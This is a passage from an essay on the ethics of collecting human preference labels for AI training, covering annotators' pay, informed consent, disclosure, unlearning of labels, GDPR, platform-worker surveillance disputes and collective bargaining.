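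Better terms are possible. Wang and colleagues report that Translated, a vendor for their preference dataset, ensures that active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage. It limits new sign-ups so that people spend less unpaid time looking for jobs, and it lets annotators appeal bad ratings. Its contracts let them keep their right to go to court. The dataset's vendors also obtained every annotator's consent to the use of the data for training models, which someone who holds the paid-work view could regard as an ordinary term of sale. Bad pay isn't an objection to the view either, because the view implies that a developer who offers unfair terms acts wrongly.

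### A dilemma over "human preferences"

A more serious difficulty is that a preference label is not much like a part-of-speech tag. The sources don't state the objection in this form, but it follows from the distinction between "about" and "from" and from how developers describe their labels. A label might record the annotator's own preference or the annotator's application of the company's instructions, and either possibility creates a problem for the developer.

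If a label reports what a worker prefers, it is information about her. The University of Washington's guidance, which Shmueli and colleagues quote, treats questions about what people think of something as usually being about those people, unlike questions of fact. Shmueli and colleagues also separate objective labels, which don't depend on the worker, from subjective ones, which may depend on her personality, culture, opinion or mood. They warn that a worker who identifies hate speech may reveal her political orientation.

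The mathematics of reward models supports this reading. If the labels report preferences, a reward model fitted to them uses a sample of people's choices to estimate how people choose. That makes it more like the blood pressure trial than a grammar exercise. The symmetry between researcher and annotator also fails, because a researcher who labels the pair in the annotator's place reports the researcher's own preference.

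A defender could agree with Whittier College that an opinion of a menu is about the menu. That seems right if the cafeteria staff want to know whether the soup is too salty, but if they want to know what students like, they are learning about the students.

If the label applies the company's instructions, the symmetry argument works well, since the company's own staff could do the same job. But the label no longer shows what the annotator prefers, let alone what people in general prefer, so training on it aligns a model with the company's preferences rather than with "human preferences". The InstructGPT researchers openly said this of their own model. Coyne calls this use of annotators "extension", and uses "misattribution" for public descriptions of training that don't match how it works. Misattribution can make responsibility for a harmful answer seem to shift from the developer to the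 annotators, even though the developer kept control.

A developer can't consistently tell annotators who ask about consent that a judgement is work done to instructions, and tell users who ask about the model's behaviour that the same judgement expresses humanity's preferences. But some labels, or some parts of a single judgement, could reflect instructions while others reflect the annotator's own preferences. For example, an annotator might follow a policy on medical advice and use her own taste to judge tone.

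Developers could still pay for labels if they admitted that labels are about annotators. People sell their opinions to market researchers, and Shmueli and colleagues stress that someone who is paid can still be a research subject. Much academic labelling would probably qualify for an exemption from full review, though only the review board or an official the university names can grant one. Under the exemption that Kaushik and colleagues discuss, the person must agree beforehand to have the information collected.

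*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a study of paid labelling that was openly about the annotators. The researchers drew out people's own experiences before asking them to label potentially hateful posts, and several described discrimination, insecure immigration status or religious hostility. Participants earned 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, gave informed consent and could withdraw at any point. An ethics board approved the study. Comparing chatbot replies is usually far less personal, but the study shows that researchers can pay annotators and also ask for their consent.

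### Judgements about the text

A defender of the paid-work view can reply that the dilemma leaves out expert judgement. The nurse who compared two bad replies about warfarin chose the one with a warning because she knows what the drug does. Her label describes the replies, as a surveyor's report describes a house, rather than her taste or the company's policy.

Coyne calls this the evidence model. Under it, developers have reason to listen even to annotators they disagree with, because the annotators may be right. Coyne's examples include a 2022 Anthropic project where researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and didn't filter the workers by agreement. In a DeepMind project from the same year, annotators judged whether replies broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice.

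AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to write detailed standards for good work in their fields, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them".

The reply works for many labels, particularly when something other than people's reactions makes one answer better. It is weaker when an annotator chooses between a blunt and a warm answer to someone panicking about a presentation. Her label may be a judgement about what would comfort most people, or it may be information about her, if she just likes the warm one. Coyne similarly distinguishes evidence about facts from evidence about a community's beliefs or preferences. Labels about facts need annotators who know the subject, while a representative sample with no special expertise can provide a community's preferences.

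The defender's other reply is to stop claiming to represent anyone. A company could say that it decides how its product behaves and hires people to apply its standards, much as a newspaper hires copy editors to apply its house style. This avoids the dilemma, because the company no longer has to claim that the annotators chose those standards. But it then can't defend a bad answer by saying that people preferred it, and it has to justify its standards to users in some other way.

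### Labelling against conscience

Perhaps value judgements are still too personal to sell like translations. Suppose the nurse is instructed to give a lower rating to any reply that sends the user to a pharmacist, because customers find such advice annoying, and she thinks this will get someone hurt.

A translator working on an anti-vaccine pamphlet may be just as unhappy, but can translate it faithfully without asserting any of it. The nurse is in the same position if she is asked which reply best fits company policy, since she can answer truthfully while thinking the policy is dangerous. But if she is asked which reply she prefers, following the instructions means misreporting her own opinion, and the dataset will record her answer as her preference.

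Real instructions can leave it unclear whose standard annotators should apply. The InstructGPT annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne argues that people with such instructions can't tell whether to apply the company's policy, their own understanding of those words or the community's. A developer can largely fix this by asking a clearer question, so misreporting isn't an unavoidable difference between labels and other work.

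A clearer question wouldn't remove the nurse's worry about contributing to harm. Her label helps raise the scores of replies that leave out the pharmacist, including replies to patients whose questions she will never see. A translated pamphlet, by contrast, stays the same after the translator finishes it. Yet programmers and textbook authors also contribute to things that reach people they will never meet, and one label among tens of thousands usually changes very little. Labeling seems to differ from other work in degree rather than in kind.

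A more important difference is that a translator can read the pamphlet and turn it down. 凤凰网 describes a woman it calls Katya, who had lost content marketing work to AI and took a job with Mercor, a company that sells training data. She was short of money and immediately signed a contract requiring a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She wrote sample questions for a chatbot, ideal answers to them and lists of criteria for judging answers. Nobody told her what the project was for or whose AI she was training, and managers referred only to "the client". She enjoyed the work and thought it paid well.

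Katya could have objected to an obviously offensive task, but she could not know whether she would have refused the project as a whole. Fair terms should therefore include enough information about the purpose of the labels for annotators to decide whether to take the job, and should let them skip an item without losing pay for the rest. An annotator who has that information and freely takes the job has agreed to the use of her labels as well as to the task.

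## The view that informed consent to use is owed and can be obtained

Suppose the nurse spends a morning comparing replies to frightened patients and picks whichever sounds more reassuring. A hospital could use her choices to train a helpline, or an insurer could use them to train a chatbot that gently talks patients out of making claims. Her work and pay would be the same either way, and nobody would connect her name with the result, but she would probably want to know how her choices would be used before she started.

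On the consent view, developers should tell annotators what their labels are for and let them refuse, because people have an interest in what others use their judgement for. The paid-work view can reach a similar rule by treating this information as part of a fair contract. The two views differ when a contract gives the buyer every right to the labels but doesn't say what they will be used for. A defender of paid work can then say that the nurse has no complaint because she sold her labels outright, while a defender of consent thinks the insurer still needed her permission.

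Defenders of the consent view still have to explain how the insurer would wrong the nurse, since training on her labels neither harms nor identifies her. The best candidate for the wrong is getting someone's help with a project while hiding what the project is. For example, an agency might pay a freelancer to remove duplicates from a list of addresses and tell her the list is for a charity, when it is for a political party she opposes. She is paid for her time, nobody will think she supports the party, and the agency could easily have hired someone else. She can still complain that the agency got her help by hiding the one fact that would have made her refuse.

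Her complaint is weaker if the agency never mentioned the party, and weaker still if it had no reason to think she would mind. Likewise, annotators have a strong complaint when a company conceals a use that it knows many of them would reject, and hardly any complaint when it uses their data to train the next version of the same assistant. Even the strong complaint is about information and the chance to refuse, and doesn't give annotators a say in how the model behaves.

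### The argument from research ethics

The fullest arguments for telling annotators more come from research ethics and start from the Belmont Report of 1978. A US commission wrote the report after the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left several hundred Black men with untreated syphilis and never told them their diagnosis. Under the report's principles, researchers should respect people's autonomy, weigh risks against benefits, and share both fairly.

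Shmueli and colleagues argue that fair pay meets only part of this standard, because well-paid annotators can still come to harm. People who annotated broadcast news for one language-data organisation reported nightmares about the task. Workers' privacy was also at risk on MTurk, which gave each worker a fixed ID that Amazon used elsewhere on its site. A web search for the ID could turn up the worker's product reviews and, through them, a name. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of revealing sensitive information as low for tagging parts of speech and medium for evaluating text, a category that includes comparing chatbot replies.

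They ask researchers to apply the Belmont principles whether or not the rules require a review. They don't conclude that every crowdworker is a research subject. That conclusion could give university researchers much more paperwork while companies carried on as before.

Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind goes further in *Human participants in AI research*, arguing that there is a strong case for counting crowdworkers as research participants. He says researchers should tell people when their participation would support the development of new AI systems, because many may not want to support it. His consent form would cover the topic, the activities, the risks and benefits, the pay, the right to withdraw and whom to contact. He also recommends telling participants the intended uses of any system their data will help build.

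McKee asks, without answering, when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them. People can consider that question only if they know what they are training, though telling them wouldn't settle it.

Both papers are about research, whereas companies collect many preference labels for products. But an annotator's interest in what the labels are used for doesn't depend on whether the result is a paper or a product. McKee thinks corporate involvement makes protection more important, because companies have commercial reasons to overlook participants' interests and far more money and legal help than participants do.

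### How often papers mention consent

Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) measured how far AI researchers followed such norms in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*. They searched the full text of accepted conference papers for words such as "annotator", "rater" and "Mechanical Turk", then read the matches by hand. They kept AI papers whose authors had collected new data from crowdworkers, and recorded whether each one discussed consent, pay and other ethical matters. The figures for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were:

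| Year | Crowdsourcing papers | Mention consent | Mention pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 37 | 1 | 4 |
| 2020 | 34 | 3 | 4 |
| 2021 | 48 | 8 | 26 |
| Total | 143 | 12 (8%) | 35 (24%) |

Psychology papers mentioned consent much more often, in 194 (72%) of the 268 papers from 2021 that used MTurk. But nearly all of those papers studied how people behave, while most of the NeurIPS papers used people to evaluate a model's output. Among behavioural studies alone, the gap is narrower, at 74% for psychology and 45% for NeurIPS. Ten of the twelve NeurIPS papers that mentioned consent were behavioural studies, so only two of the 121 non-behavioural papers mentioned it. Consent was therefore mentioned least often in the kind of paper closest to preference labelling.

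A paper can fail to mention consent that its authors obtained, so these figures measure reporting better than practice. Reporting can also change quickly. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with a question about wages but none about consent, and the share of papers that mentioned pay rose from 12% to 54%.

In a newer count, McKee used a language model to review 9,556 papers and found 838 that had collected original data from people. Among these, 43.8% of the NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 reported consent, but only 2.6% of the papers from 2021 to 2023 at AAAI, another large AI conference, did. The NeurIPS figure doesn't show a sudden improvement over the older count, because McKee's also included volunteers and user studies, and the two counts overlap in 2021. Both are now out of date, and neither covers the labels that vendors sell to chatbot companies.

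### What workers know when they agree

Interviews give a better idea of how consent goes wrong. For *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed twelve people (three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers). They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one.

One of the activists used to annotate data on MTurk. Tagging photos of border crossings for one task made her realise that her work could serve purposes she disagreed with. She gave up the task and now campaigns for data workers' rights. She had always been free to turn down tasks, but until then she hadn't known enough to decide which ones to refuse.

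Another interviewee took a job as a commercial content moderator. Recruiters told her that the work might be slightly challenging and showed her some samples. She then had to watch gruesome videos of a war in her home country. She had agreed to moderate material like the samples, so the videos went beyond the scope of her consent, whether that scope depends on what she intended or on what the recruiters could reasonably take her to mean. She also hadn't realised that her work was training an AI system.

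A third woman, who has clinical training, annotates therapy sessions for a mental-health company. She knows what the model is for and is glad to help therapists. If a session is too upsetting, she can say so and the company gives her another. Her case shows that a worker can refuse part of a job without losing the job. By contrast, a volunteer who moderates an online community knows that its posts train language models, but can object only by leaving. She described herself as a reluctant participant.

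Ajmani and colleagues recruited partly through advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people with grievances may be easier to find. None of these four stories involves comparing chatbot replies. The interviews show how consent can fail, and in one case succeed, but not how often either happens.

The former MTurk annotator also complained that some consent forms are very long. She said that most workers skip them and click "okay" because "time is money". Workers paid by the task lose income when they stop to read, so a developer can collect thousands of signatures from people who don't know what they signed. She wants short forms that state the intended use of the data.

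Task designers often have little guidance on what to disclose to workers. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 designers for *Locating Risk*, 16 from industry and 7 from universities, about warning workers before distressing tasks, such as labelling hate speech or provoking a model into harmful replies. They found no shared standard. One designer assumed crowdworkers were used to such material from the internet. Another asked colleagues how much harmful content workers should see. Some gave explicit warnings, while others thought an honest description was enough or just added keywords such as "toxicity".

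Some designers asked workers whether they wanted to continue and let them leave without penalty. Another designer told workers they could quit at any time without it counting against them, but those who quit lost their pay. That makes quitting hardest for the people who most need the money. One industry designer said nothing would happen to someone who ignored the company's rules on informing workers. Another said a quality department reviewed every task before launch, which seems to have been unusual.

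### PRISM

Some researchers have done much better. In *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe PRISM, a dataset of human feedback unrelated to the 2026 study of the same name. They present informed consent and fair pay as both part of treating participation as work, so they didn't have to choose between what participants are owed as workers and what they are owed as research subjects.

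They recruited 1,500 English-speaking adults through Prolific, a site that connects researchers with paid participants. Two groups roughly matched the UK and US populations by age, ethnicity and gender. Most of the rest came through separate studies for 33 other countries, with quotas to stop the countries with the most Prolific workers from dominating. The participants were born in 75 countries. They earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average.

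An ethics board approved both stages of the study. Before the opening survey, the researchers checked that participants were over 18, obtained their informed consent and gave them a short introduction to language models. In the survey, they asked participants to describe their backgrounds and values, and to write their own instructions for how an AI should behave. Almost all participants then talked to models about subjects of their choice. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a reply good.

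In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a code links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Ordinary preference data loses this information. Kirk and colleagues used it to test how much the choice of participants matters, and in the version they presented at NeurIPS, they found that it matters a lot. One model fell seven places in the ranking when only people from Asia rated it, and another rose seven places when only people from Africa did.

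They also simulated letting a small group choose a model for everyone. In each run, they drew between 10 and 100 people, found the model this group rated highest, and checked how well it suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that others disliked. In the US sample, groups of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people chose models that suited the population well on average but left non-white participants worse off. Even the most popular model in the US sample had only a 45% chance of ranking first when someone saw it beside three others.

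PRISM shows that researchers can ask for consent, pay people and record disagreement in the same project. It doesn't show how many participants read or understood what they agreed to. The profiles also create a privacy risk, because people discussed religion, abortion and their relationships. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, searched for identifying details and banned attempts to identify anyone, but they acknowledge that some risk remains.

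Kirk and colleagues published their data for others to use, and suggested uses that range from personalised chatbots to research on public attitudes. Nobody could have listed all of those for participants in advance, so consent to join such a project has to be broad, like a biobank donor's. They also call this kind of participation "thin", because the people whose feedback improves language models don't usually share in the profits.

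### What developers would have to disclose

McKee's recommendations cover the purpose of the work and the intended uses of the system. The same reasoning supports a longer list, since other facts could also lead a reasonable annotator to refuse:

| Fact | Why it might change someone's mind |
|---|---|
| Client | Some people would refuse to work for a particular company, or for any army or political party. |
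| Purpose | The nurse might help train a hospital helpline but not a chatbot that discourages claims. |
| Type of model | Someone might help train a chatbot but not a system that acts without anyone checking it. |
| Reuse | The client may later train a different product on the same labels. |
| Resale | The next owner may have aims that the annotator would never have supported. |
| Retention | The longer a company keeps labels, the more time there is for new uses or a data leak. |

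Annotators also need to know about upsetting content and whether they can skip an item without losing pay. All this fits into a short notice: "You will compare replies to patients, some of them seriously ill. Northfield, a health insurer, will use your choices to train a chatbot that answers questions about claims. It may reuse them for later versions of this chatbot for five years, but will not sell them. You can skip any item without losing pay." The notice takes less than half a minute to read and can link to the details.

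The notice covers later versions of the same chatbot but not a system for setting premiums. Northfield would have to ask again or collect new labels for that. This limits what annotators have to foresee and lets the company make ordinary changes without asking. The notice should also give the last date on which someone can withdraw their labels, since the labels' influence is much harder to remove once a model has been trained on them.

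### Trade secrets, cost and biased answers

A company preparing a new product may not want thousands of freelancers to know about it. That is a legitimate reason to withhold some details, but seldom all of them. McKee notes that companies sometimes ask research participants to sign confidentiality agreements. A company that trusts such agreements to protect what annotators see during the work can often trust them to protect a sentence about the work's purpose too.

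A health insurer that can't risk revealing its name can still tell annotators that it is a health insurer and that it is withholding its name, so that people who care can decline. The vendor, who knows the client, could also ask annotators in advance which industries or uses they would refuse, and send them only work that avoids those. Annotators would then have some power to refuse without learning the client's name, though they would have to trust the vendor.

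The notice itself costs little. At PRISM's rate of pay, two minutes' reading costs 30p a person, or £450 for 1,500 people, and paying for that time would also remove workers' main reason for skipping the form. Losing workers could be a bigger problem. Two of the designers in *Locating Risk* worried that extensive screening or disclosure would leave them with too few people and delay their projects. This is a real drawback, but if many people leave once they know the purpose, the developer was relying on their ignorance.

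Biased answers are a harder problem, because annotators who know that the client is an insurer may favour whatever they think an insurer wants. Several designers told Qian and colleagues that too much information could prime workers or change who took part. One had disguised a study of sensitive topics as a request for opinions about a computer system. Others believed that warnings improve the data because workers who know what to expect give fuller answers. One had noticed short, vague responses after failing to warn people properly. These are the designers' impressions, and nobody in the study measured the effect.

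A developer could test whether a full notice distorts annotators' answers by giving half of them a full notice and half a vaguer one, then comparing their labels. If it did, the developer could withhold the detail that caused the distortion until the work was done, then explain it and let people remove their labels before training. McKee recommends a similar debriefing for studies that have a good reason to deceive participants. This is second best, because people will have done work they might have refused, but they can still keep their judgements out of the model.

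Disclosure could also bias a dataset by changing who contributes to it. If people who dislike insurers turn down Northfield's task, its chatbot will learn from those who don't mind them, and patients who distrust insurers may find it worse. Northfield could try to recruit sceptics, perhaps by offering better terms. But it can't fairly keep them in the sample by hiding who it is, because they would then have the same complaint as the freelancer.

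## The view that individual consent cannot carry the weight

Suppose the nurse reads Northfield's notice, agrees to it and starts comparing replies. Some critics would still say that her agreement justifies very little, for two separate reasons. First, she can't foresee what a model will do with her judgements, and she can't take them back once it has learned from them. Second, if she badly needs the money, she may not be free to refuse. A retired doctor who compares replies out of curiosity has only the first problem. A worker behind on the rent would have the second even if Northfield could erase every trace of her labels on request.

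### Agreeing to something nobody can foresee

Pistilli and Trevelin make the first argument about personal data, such as the photographs, voices and posts that developers use to train generative AI systems. They think consent to such training fails in three ways.

The *scope problem* is that people can't know what they are agreeing to. A voice actor might let a company use her recordings for audiobooks, but a model trained on them could also make her voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. The *temporality problem* is that the agreement has no natural end. After a person withdraws, the model keeps what it learned from their data, developers keep adapting it, and its outputs can become training data for other models. Pistilli and Trevelin use "consent decay" to describe how these later uses drift from the original permission. The *autonomy trap* is that agreeing now can reduce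 a person's choices later. Someone who shares their financial history may help train an algorithm that later rates them a poor risk for a loan.

A label can also affect much more than the comparison it records. The nurse's choice between two replies about warfarin helps train a reward model, which may then score millions of answers about headaches, diets and insurance claims. The developer can reuse the same data to train its next language model. It can also use the finished chatbot to judge answers for a successor, so the nurse's choice influences a model whose developers have never seen her label.

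The nurse has less to fear from this than the voice actor, because nothing the chatbot says will sound like her. She can consent without foreseeing every answer, just as Manson's car owner doesn't have to approve each turn. She is more likely to object to a new purpose, such as a system for setting premiums, and Northfield's notice excludes that. The scope problem is therefore a good reason to distrust open-ended consent to "training AI", but a weaker reason to distrust consent to a named product.

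The autonomy trap fits annotators better. In a survey of US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. One respondent had rated AI tasks that were about rating AI tasks.

People can validly agree to things that narrow their options, as when someone sells a shop and promises not to open another nearby. The seller could have kept the shop by refusing, but an annotator who refuses to help automate her own job will probably lose it anyway, because someone else will do the labelling. This doesn't make her consent invalid, but it means that refusing doesn't protect her. Each worker may then have good reason to accept the work, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did it.

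### What withdrawal would take

Under the GDPR, people who consent to the use of their personal data can withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. This covers a preference label only if someone can still link it to the annotator. Even then, the label has often done its work before she asks for it back, and removing its influence takes several steps:

| Step | What it achieves | What remains |
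|---|---|---|
| Delete the row | Keeps the label out of future training | The models already trained on it, and any copies of the dataset |
| Retrain the reward model | Removes the label's effect on the scores | The language model trained on the old scores |
| Retrain the language model | Removes the label's effect on this model | Later models that learned from the old one's answers or judgements |

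DPO has no separate reward model, so a developer that used it would skip the middle step.

A company is unlikely to retrain a large model every time someone withdraws consent, but it could collect the requests and leave those people's labels out of the next version. Pistilli and Trevelin report that the French data protection authority, the CNIL, has recommended periodic retraining to honor such requests where the burden isn't disproportionate. They doubt this is practical, given the money and energy retraining takes.

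Researchers who work on machine unlearning look for cheaper ways to get the same result. Write $A$ for the training procedure, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset and $\mathcal{F}$ for the rows to forget. An unlearning procedure $U$ starts from the trained model and aims for:

$$U\big(A(\mathcal{D}),\, \mathcal{D},\, \mathcal{F}\big) \approx A(\mathcal{D}\setminus\mathcal{F})$$

The right-hand side is a model trained from the start without the forgotten rows. The two sides should be hard to tell apart, allowing for the randomness in any training run.

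Developers could prepare for withdrawals, an approach Pistilli and Trevelin consider promising. In a method called SISA, the developer splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs. A developer could train ten reward models, each on data from a tenth of the annotators, and average their scores. If the nurse withdrew, the developer would have to retrain only one of the ten. But the chatbot would already have learned from the average of all ten, so the developer would still have to correct it.

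*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) describes a method that adjusts both the reward model and the language model. It first uses negative gradients to reduce the influence of selected comparisons on the reward model. Ordinary training changes a model's parameters in small steps that lower the loss on each comparison, while this method takes steps that raise the loss on the selected ones. It then fine-tunes the existing language model instead of repeating all of RLHF. The fine-tuning has to allow for the possibility that the altered reward model is worse on other prompts.

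Using negative gradients to unlearn a preference label can reverse the label instead of erasing it. The loss for one row is $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the chosen reply's lead over the rejected one. Training raises $d$, and a negative gradient lowers it. Suppose the nurse's label had increased reply B's lead over reply A from 0.5 to 0.8. Unlearning the label should bring the lead back to 0.5. If the developer overshoots and the lead falls below zero, the reward model will score A above B, as if the nurse had chosen the reply she rejected. The developer can't be sure where to stop without training a model that never had her label, which unlearning was supposed to make unnecessary.

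It is also hard to check that a model has forgotten a label. A tester can check for a forgotten fact by asking the model about it, but a label only slightly changes the probabilities of many answers. *Leveraging Machine Unlearning for Cost-Efficient Preference Alignment* (2025) compares several unlearning methods on preference data, including full retraining. One of its measures is membership inference, an attempt to determine whether an example was in the training data.

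Both papers use unlearning to make models behave better, not to let annotators withdraw. A more relevant experiment would remove everything one annotator had labelled and compare the result with a model retrained without that person's labels. This would take fairly little compute on a small reward model.

The nurse's consent can be valid even if withdrawal stays impractical. Sun acknowledges that some consent is irrevocable, and under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. But people need better information before they agree to something they can't undo, and a company shouldn't promise a right to withdraw that it can't honour. This is another reason for the notice to state the last date for withdrawing labels.

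### Consent at work

Under the GDPR, consent must also be free. According to the law's preamble, consent isn't a valid ground for using someone's data where there is a clear imbalance between that person and whoever is using it. European regulators have long advised employers not to rely on consent for most data about their staff, because workers may fear the consequences of refusing. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find work through apps and websites. EU legislators likewise wrote in it that these workers' consent "cannot be assumed to be freely given".

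Companies can still use workers' data on other legal grounds, such as a "legitimate interest" that they must weigh against the worker's rights. Distrust of consent can therefore leave workers with less say, because a company that relies on another ground doesn't need to ask them.

The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues in *Data Laws at Work* (2025) that EU data laws make a category error by treating workers as if they were consumers. She sees this as a more basic problem than pressure to consent. A shopper who dislikes a website's terms can usually go elsewhere, but an employee has a legal duty to follow the employer's instructions and needs the wage to live. Dubal thinks that workers mainly need secure jobs, predictable pay and dignity, and that rights to information and consent do little to provide them.

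Dubal's main evidence comes from drivers for the taxi apps Uber and Ola. With help from a union and the non-profit Worker Info Exchange, eleven drivers in Britain, the Netherlands and Portugal went to court to learn how the apps' algorithms set their pay, shared out work and flagged them for dismissal. They won the right to this information on appeal in Amsterdam, but the companies went on managing them in much the same way. Ola had changed its rules by the time of the ruling, and when Dubal wrote, Uber had paid a large penalty but still had not supplied adequate information.

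Dubal writes about how companies manage workers, not what they do with the finished work. Information is sometimes more useful to annotators than it was to the drivers, because an annotator who learns that her labels will train a surveillance system can skip the task if she can afford to, while a driver who learns how an algorithm sets her fares still has to accept them.

### Who can afford to refuse

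AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The workers included search raters, content moderators and people who evaluate chatbots. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, but only 30% said they were paid for that time.

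Workers could also lose access to the work without warning. In the survey, 31% said they had been suspended, and 88% of those had received no pay during the suspension. Outlier, Scale AI's platform, suspended one worker for three months. The worker got what looked like an automated reply from support and had no formal way to appeal. A manager later arranged for the account to be restored.

Some consent forms offered little choice. Employers asked 70% of the workers to sign a form agreeing to see sensitive content. Most of the workers said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11% said they would be fired for not signing. A contractor on Google projects remembered managers saying the form was mandatory. Such a form may show that a worker knew about the content, but not that she was free to refuse it.

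The survey can't show how common these conditions are across the industry, because the union and advocacy group that ran it found people through social media and worker networks, where those with complaints may be easier to reach. It also doesn't report separately on people who compare chatbot replies. More than half of the workers had another job. Others valued flexible work from home because disabilities or family duties ruled out most alternatives. Workers in poorer countries may have even less choice. The German development agency GIZ (2026) links the growth of data work there to high youth unemployment and weak legal safeguards.

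### The dispute over Outlier

A company is using workers' agreement as a defence in the current dispute over Outlier, which concerns surveillance of the workers, not the use of their labels. On 27 October 2026, noyb filed two complaints in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands, each on behalf of one worker. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, more than 900,000 freelancers work through the platform.

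Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, sorts the allegations into three groups. The complaints allege that tracking tools passed details of people's work sessions to companies such as LinkedIn, Facebook and TikTok, that workers had to scan their faces repeatedly to prove their identity, and that Scale AI failed to answer when workers asked for their own data. Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead, and the complaints went to several national regulators.

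Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate", as EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports. The company said it discloses its practices and requires contributors' consent, and that its tools prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and ensure correct pay.

But Scale AI doesn't always rely on consent in the legal sense. On some projects, a separate tool captures the worker's screen about once a minute. According to Popular AI, the company's notice about this tool states that it relies on legitimate interests, not GDPR consent. Workers who refuse the monitoring can stay on Outlier but can't do paid sessions on those projects. The notice doesn't cover the trackers or face scans, so it doesn't establish whether those are lawful.

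Saying that workers "agreed" can mean different things. A worker who clicks a button to share her screen has agreed in an ordinary sense, and the click is some evidence that she knew about the monitoring. Consent under the GDPR would also require that she could refuse without losing out. So when a company defends itself by saying that workers agreed, what they would have lost by refusing matters. The same would apply if Scale AI defended its use of their labels this way. No regulator seems to have ruled on the complaints yet.

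### Hard bargains

Tech Policy Press quotes a Scale AI statement that contributors to data work platforms "choose when and how much they work". Many do, and some choose platform work because they prefer it to other jobs. Even those with no good alternative may consent validly.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer, who wrote *Exploitation* (1996), defended this last possibility, that a bargain can be unfair even when both sides gain from it and validly consent. On his account, coercion depends on what a person already has a right to, so an offer that only adds an option isn't coercive, however poor the other options are. If the nurse has no savings and a vendor offers her $15 an hour, she has one more option than before, and declaring her consent void would not give her a better one.

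Wertheimer's argument is a good answer to the claim that need alone invalidates consent, but it gives much less support to a company that changes the terms for people who already work for it. Suppose the vendor tells the nurse, a year into the job, that she must accept wider use of her labels or lose her account and the $400 she has already earned. That is a threat, because the money is hers. If she would lose only future tasks, it is a threat only if she has a right to them, and most freelancers have little such right. The law can reasonably be stricter than Wertheimer about such cases, since a regulator can't investigate the finances of every worker who clicks "agree".

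Even valid consent shows only that Northfield has her permission, not that the terms are fair. She can complain about low pay without claiming that she never agreed to it.

### Collective alternatives

A single annotator seldom has the power to get better terms, so critics of individual consent often recommend collective bargaining. A report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity describes two successes. In 2023, workers who rate Google's search results won a raise from as little as $10 an hour to $14. In 2024, Google Help workers at the contractor Accenture negotiated severance pay, notice of layoffs and a ban on software that monitors their keystrokes and mouse movements. None of the terms the report highlights limits what a company may train on workers' labels.

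A union could ask for such a limit, for instance a vote before the company uses labels to train a product in a new industry. This would partly help the annotator who can't save her job by refusing alone, because a company would find it much harder to replace everyone at once. The company could still do so by hiring in another country or switching to AI feedback. A majority might also accept a use that the nurse rejects, so she would still need a right to opt out.

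Organising is difficult for annotators, who often work alone for different vendors under confidentiality agreements. In the United States, independent contractors who bargain together over pay also risk breaking competition law. The Dutch research group SOMO cites a 2024 investigation by *Intercept Brasil*, which found that a crowdwork platform used by Google made workers waive their right to collective legal action.

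Workers could also exercise their data rights collectively. Under the GDPR, a non-profit can bring a complaint for an individual worker, as noyb did. Worker Info Exchange has helped some drivers get their jobs back by requesting their data, although Dubal stresses that this takes a lot of time.

The Platform Work Directive adds stronger rules, which member states had until 2 December 2026 to put into national law. Platforms must assess every two years how their automated systems affect workers, and share the results with workers' representatives. The directive also bans some kinds of data processing, including processing data about workers' emotional state or private beliefs. That might stop a platform from inferring annotators' politics from their labels. Dubal considers these bans the most promising part of the directive, because they stop harmful practices directly instead of only making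 them visible.

These rules concern data about workers and how platforms manage them. They don't determine which products a client may train on the labels, or how those products should behave. A union contract could keep the nurse's labels away from an insurer's chatbot, but the patients who use the chatbot would have no part in negotiating the contract.

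## The view that labels need public authority, not only the annotator's consent

Suppose every annotator on Northfield's project has read the notice, earns a good wage and would gladly do the work again. Northfield then has their permission to train its claims chatbot on their labels. But the patients who will use the chatbot haven't agreed to anything, and the annotators can't agree for them, because people can waive only their own rights.

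On the public authority view, whoever decides how an AI system behaves needs standing to decide for the people it affects if they can't protect themselves by choosing another system. Someone who tries three chatbots and keeps her favourite has little reason to complain about its tone. But a patient whose insurer offers only one way to ask about a claim can't switch, and a chatbot that millions of people consult about politics can affect people who never use it. Developers may still owe annotators a choice about the use of their labels, but that choice can't give anyone standing to decide for the other people affected.

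### What annotators are there to do

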